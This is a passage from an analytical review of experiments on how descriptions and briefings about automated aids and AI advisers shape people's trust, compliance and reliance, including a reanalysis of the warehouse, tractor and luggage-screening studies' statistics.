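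Skill may not be the whole explanation. The gap for the AI was about 4 points among the public's best scorers and about 8 points among all the cadets, many of whom did not have perfect scores. But with only five practice pictures, about 3% of people who guess every time will get a perfect score, and their presence would shrink the gap among the public's best scorers. Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores only when predicting who would follow wrong advice, and a score out of five is too coarse to remove differences in skill. A more informative test would compare cadets and civilians with the same practice score to see whether the description still affected the cadets more.

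If skill does make people more responsive to descriptions, this appears to contradict the signal detection analysis, in which a label should matter most to those who can see least. The two may still be compatible, because the analysis assumes an operator who is trying to find the answer but cannot see it. A participant who scores 52% on clear pictures more likely misunderstood the task or wasn't trying, and someone who ignores the aircraft will probably ignore a sentence about the adviser too.

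Inattentive respondents, a known problem in online surveys, do not seem to have been concentrated in the matched sample. Its practice scores were not clearly worse than everyone else's, since the full sample, with an average age of 46, also got only 53% right. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes people who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish and collect the reward. Pew has found that such respondents disproportionately claim to be young, which would put them in the age group that Kahn and colleagues selected. YouGov, which conducted the American and Russian surveys for Horowitz and Kahn, has run online opt-in polls, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024).

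The effect of the three years between the surveys is harder to assess. The public answered before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets two and a half years after it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters, because identifying aircraft takes no technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* offers some support for the claim about AI knowledge. In its 2026 survey, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of AI, up from 50% in late 2024, but respondents correctly judged only 48% of statements about it, and daily users did hardly better.

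Experience of AI has changed much more than knowledge of it, though, particularly among the young. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who had used ChatGPT rose from 33% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. People who have seen a chatbot make confident mistakes may now care more about whether a system has been tested. If so, the 2025 cadets should have responded more strongly than the 2022 public to an AI's testing history, but not to a human analyst's. Kahn and colleagues do not report a test of this. Repeating the survey with civilians of the same age as the cadets would be the simplest way to learn how much the delay contributed.

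## Briefings that praise or disparage an aid

Participants in the aircraft experiments received only one sentence about the advisers' testing history. People who use real equipment usually get more information than that from a salesperson, a manual or a trainer, and they seldom hear the words "expert" or "novice". Experiments with fuller briefings show that people's expectations of an aid are easy to change. It is less certain that briefings change what people do, or that, as is commonly claimed, the effect wears off within half an hour.

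### What a description does to expectations

*Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) reports three experiments from a project for Deere & Company, a farm machinery maker. In the first, 53 students estimated how often automated systems in general perform as intended. An experimenter then read them one of two descriptions of a system that signals when a truck is fully loaded, and they estimated how often that system would perform properly.

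In the version the researchers used later, the flattering text described a company that had worked in the field since 1975 and whose system set the industry standard in tests. It said the system would perform "at a high level with no performance errors". In the unflattering text, the company had started in 2000, had not yet begun testing its prototype, and expected it to perform "at a low level with some performance errors".

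The flattering text raised the average estimate from 90% to 95%, and the unflattering one lowered it from 87% to 72%. This supports the suspicion that a gap between the expert-label and novice-label groups comes mostly from the novice label, because people already expect automation to work well. But estimates that start at 90% have little room to rise, and the first question was about automation in general, not this system.

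The difference between the texts is less subtle than Mayer and colleagues say, because the unflattering description, like the novice text in Spain's radar experiment, includes a direct statement about performance. When students then predicted poor performance, their predictions matched what they had been told.

Stating a percentage also shapes what people expect of an aid. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people an aid that was right 75% of the time and described it as 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. Before using it, people expected roughly the figure they had heard.

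A friendlier name had much less effect in Drzakowski (2005), *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*. In the experiment, 253 students searched X-rays of luggage for guns and knives with help from a weapons detector, which their training called either "your automated assistant" or "the Automatic Weapon Detector". Students given the friendlier name liked the detector slightly more (3.04 against 2.87 on a scale up to 5), but the difference was not significant. Drzakowski measured liking only after a 20-minute task, so an early effect could have faded by then.

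### From expectations to checking

In Mayer and colleagues' second experiment, students controlled a simulated tractor while an aid warned them of obstacles. They could hold down the space bar to look at the field themselves, but could not steer while doing so. The aid was right on 90% of 120 events. Over half an hour, students told that the aid was proven and highly reliable looked at the field about twice on average, compared with 31 times for those told it was a prototype.

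These averages come from only five people in each group. The simulator had malfunctioned for seven others. The researchers also excluded two people, one of whom had heard the flattering description, for checking far more than the rest. Their cutoff was one standard deviation above the mean, which would remove about one person in six from a normal distribution. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a large effect.

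The third experiment was much larger, with 60 young adults and 60 older adults averaging 71 years old. They managed a warehouse for about 80 minutes, in four blocks of 40 trucks. Their main job was to match the barcodes of incoming packages. The aid alerted them when a truck was full and ready to leave. They could look inside the truck before sending it off, but this hid the barcodes. For some people the aid erred only by signaling trucks that were not yet full, and for others only by missing full ones. It was right 90% of the time in the first three blocks.

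One group heard the flattering description and another the unflattering one. A third group heard that the aid was very reliable but could make two kinds of error, which the briefing explained using a smoke alarm. Mayer and colleagues call this third version the standard briefing because experimenters often give similar instructions.

The main measure was dependence, which seems to mean acting on the aid's signal, or the absence of one, without looking inside the truck. In the first block, young adults depended on the aid for 58% of trucks after the flattering description, 41% after the unflattering one and 35% after the standard briefing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups is about 2 to 33 percentage points, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

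Among older adults, results under the flattering and unflattering descriptions differed by less than five points, which was not significant. Older adults depended on the aid more than young adults overall, and they may have found it harder to both handle the packages and check the trucks.

By contrast, Mayer and colleagues report that Madhavan and Wiegmann's expert label did not affect compliance or reliance when the luggage aid was 90% reliable. They suggest that the description had more influence in the warehouse study because doing two tasks at once kept people from noticing how good the aid was. The warehouse participants could also vary how often they checked, whereas those in the luggage task only accepted or rejected advice on an image they had already seen.

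### When checking was worth the trouble

In the warehouse, sending a truck away too early because of a wrong alert is equivalent to a false alarm. The published results don't include the number of these mistakes, but the scoring shows when it made sense to look before sending the truck away.

A full truck earned 100 points, and one that left too early lost 200. If one alert in ten was wrong, sending trucks off without checking them earned 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 points on average. Someone who checked, and waited if necessary, could earn 100. A young adult gained 10 points for each package matched correctly and lost 10 for each mistake, so a check that turned a correct match into a mistake lost only about 20 points. Checking after an alert was therefore worthwhile for young adults whose aid gave wrong alerts, but had no benefit for those whose aid never did.

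The flattering description therefore encouraged a mistake with one version of the aid and a sensible habit with the other, and people did not know which version they had. The practical harm was probably small. In the first block, compliance was about 16 percentage points higher after the flattering description than after the unflattering one. There were about four wrong alerts in 20 minutes, so if the gap applied equally to those, roughly 0.6 more trucks would leave too early in that time.

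### Does the effect wear off?

Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effect of the descriptions had disappeared by the second block, but their averages for young adults do not clearly support this.

| Young adults' compliance | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering description | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| Unflattering description | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| Standard briefing | 49% | 55% | 54% |
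| Gap between flattering and unflattering | 15.8 points | 15.5 points | 10.5 points |

(The first three figures for Block 1 are reconstructions. The printed averages of 48%, 39% and 27% contradict the differences between groups that the researchers give a few lines later, and also the averages for the two versions of the aid. The figures in the table fit both.)

The gap between the flattering and unflattering descriptions was nearly the same in the first and second blocks. The overall test lost its significance partly because the standard group, which had been lowest, moved into the middle. Comparing the flattering and unflattering groups directly gives a p-value of about .05 in the first block and .08 in the second. The effect of the briefings on reliance didn't decline steadily either, since its p-value was just under .05 in the first block, .17 in the second and .10 in the third.

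The researchers analysed each block separately and do not report a test of whether the effect changed from one to the next. With 20 young adults per group, such a test would probably have been inconclusive. The effect may well have faded, but this experiment can't show that it lasted only 20 minutes. (A 2008 work from the same university, *The manipulation of user expectancies*, probably describes the same experiment, so it should not count as a second finding.)

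Barg-Walkow and Rogers followed people for much longer, over two days in one experiment and four in another. The aid was 75% reliable. People who had heard that it was 60% reliable underestimated it throughout both experiments, while people who had heard 90% gave estimates that did not differ from the true figure after the first day. This difference is odd because both groups had started 15 points from the true figure.

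A possible explanation is that everyone gives errors slightly too much weight. The counting model from the luggage experiment illustrates this. Suppose people believe the stated accuracy as firmly as if they had seen 100 trials, then see 200 trials with an aid that is right 75% of the time. If they count errors and successes equally, those told 90% end with an estimate of 80%, and those told 60% end with 70%. If they count each error they see as 1.25 errors, the estimates are 77% and 67%. The first group's estimate is now close to the aid's true accuracy, but only because the extra weight on errors offsets the inflated figure they were told.

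On this account, the flattering briefing did not backfire. Unlike Madhavan and Wiegmann's reversal, this pattern does not suggest that people penalised errors more heavily when they had high expectations.

### An unflattering briefing compared with none

Neither radar experiment compared its expert and novice aids with an unlabelled one. Madhavan's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* comes closest to supplying half of that comparison. Forty students at Old Dominion University screened 400 X-ray images of luggage, 20% of which contained a knife. They saw each image for four seconds, read the aid's answer, gave their own and learned whether they were right. The aid was 70% reliable in one half of the task and 90% in the other.

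One group heard only that an automated aid would assist them. The other read how the system had been developed and what it did. The text also said that the system was new and that its credibility was not yet established. Madhavan based this text on a description from the earlier luggage experiment with Wiegmann.

Students who had read the description trusted the aid more, rating it 6.90 on average compared with 5.59 (p = .008). When the aid was 70% reliable, they also relied on it more, agreeing with 74% of its "absent" verdicts compared with 63% in the other group. At 90% reliability, reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. Madhavan also reports that they complied significantly more with "present" verdicts, at 62% compared with 55%, but the p-value is .07 and the paper's threshold is .05.

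Madhavan concludes that the information led to more appropriate use of the aid, which is plausible for reliance. If the 70% aid made errors equally often on bags with and without a knife, its "absent" verdicts were right about 90% of the time, because most bags contained no knife. The aid would have given about 124 "absent" verdicts in 200 trials. Agreeing with 11% more of them means about 14 fewer "present" answers. If these were spread evenly, about 12 would have been false alarms and one or two would have been hits.

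A description that raised trust could therefore have reduced false alarms, the opposite of what happened in the radar experiments, where the aid never advised "absent". The extra compliance, if it was real, would mostly have added false alarms unless participants also had better evidence from the image, because under the same assumption only 37% of the aid's "present" verdicts were right. Madhavan does not report hits or false alarms, so this is a calculation of what probably happened.

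The experiment also can't show which part of the description mattered. Madhavan suggests that knowing how the system worked gave students a greater sense of control. If that raised their trust despite the warning about the system's credibility, the warning alone could still have lowered trust. A third group that read the same technical details without the warning would have separated the two effects.

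The warehouse experiment gives some evidence that an unflattering description need not reduce use of an aid. Young adults who heard the unflattering description depended on the aid slightly more than those who heard the standard briefing. Among older adults, compliance in the first block was 81% after the unflattering description and 62% after the standard briefing, although the overall difference between the briefings was not significant (p = .09). But the standard briefing explained how the aid could fail, which may have given people a better reason to check it than a general prediction of poor performance did.

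### Beliefs that do not become behaviour

A briefing can change people's beliefs about an aid without changing their behaviour. In the tractor experiment, students who heard the standard briefing expected the aid to detect 77% of obstacles, closer to the high-expectation group's 86% than to the low-expectation group's 59%. Yet the standard group checked the field about as often as the low-expectation group. Mayer and colleagues say the same thing happened in the warehouse. Barg-Walkow and Rogers also found few differences in how much people used the aid, even though one group kept underestimating it for days.

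The warehouse scoring may be one reason. If looking inside a truck loses a young adult at most 20 points, and a truck that leaves too early scores 300 points less than one that leaves full, looking is worthwhile unless more than about 93% of alerts are correct. Someone who believes the aid is 60% reliable and someone who believes it is 90% reliable should therefore both look. A briefing would change a rational person's behaviour only if it moved their belief across that threshold, as the flattering description of an error-free aid might have done. The threshold would be different in a task with different scoring, so the same change in belief could have a large effect in one experiment and none in another.

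An individual's trust in an aid does sometimes predict how they use it. Drzakowski made the weapons detector optional for 129 of the students, and those who trusted it more before the task used it more (standardised coefficient 0.32). Trust after the task predicted use slightly better (0.39). The other 124 students had to use the detector on every bag, and those who trusted it more at the end had caught fewer of its errors (−0.36).

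These figures do not isolate the effect of a briefing. Drzakowski told some students that the detector was right 85% of the time and never broke down, and others that it was right 65% of the time and might fail, but in each case this was true. The students also watched it work for a minute before rating their trust. Even so, the better detector's advantage at that point was only about a third of a point on the trust scale. (The table of averages credits the higher trust to the worse detector, but the positive correlation beside it indicates that the labels are swapped.)

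People's general preconceptions affect their trust in an aid less once they have used it. In Drzakowski's experiment, participants' general tendency to trust machines predicted their trust in the detector before the task (r = 0.23) but not after 20 minutes of using it.

People in the warehouse seem to have learned much more from whether the aid's alerts were right than from whether its silence was justified. A wrong alert is easy to notice because it calls for an action. Young adults whose aid gave wrong alerts complied with 47% of alerts in the first block and 35% in the third, while compliance rose from 68% to 72% among those whose alerts were always right. The gap in compliance between these two groups therefore grew from 21 to 37 points, while the gap between the flattering and unflattering descriptions stayed the same or shrank. Reliance did not differ significantly between the two versions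 of the aid in any block.

They also responded poorly when Mayer and colleagues lowered the aid's reliability to 60% in the last block without telling anyone. Young adults whose aid gave wrong alerts still complied with 34% of them, about the same as before, even though sending a truck off without looking now lost an average of 20 points instead of earning 70.

An accurate briefing might have helped at that point. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a paper on an aid for detecting underwater mines, describes earlier work in which operators who knew an aid's reliability relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. Mayer and colleagues worry that telling people about possible errors makes them depend on an aid too little. In the warehouse, such caution was a mistake only if it made people check alerts that were never wrong, and they could have avoided this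 if the briefing had specified which kind of error their aid made.
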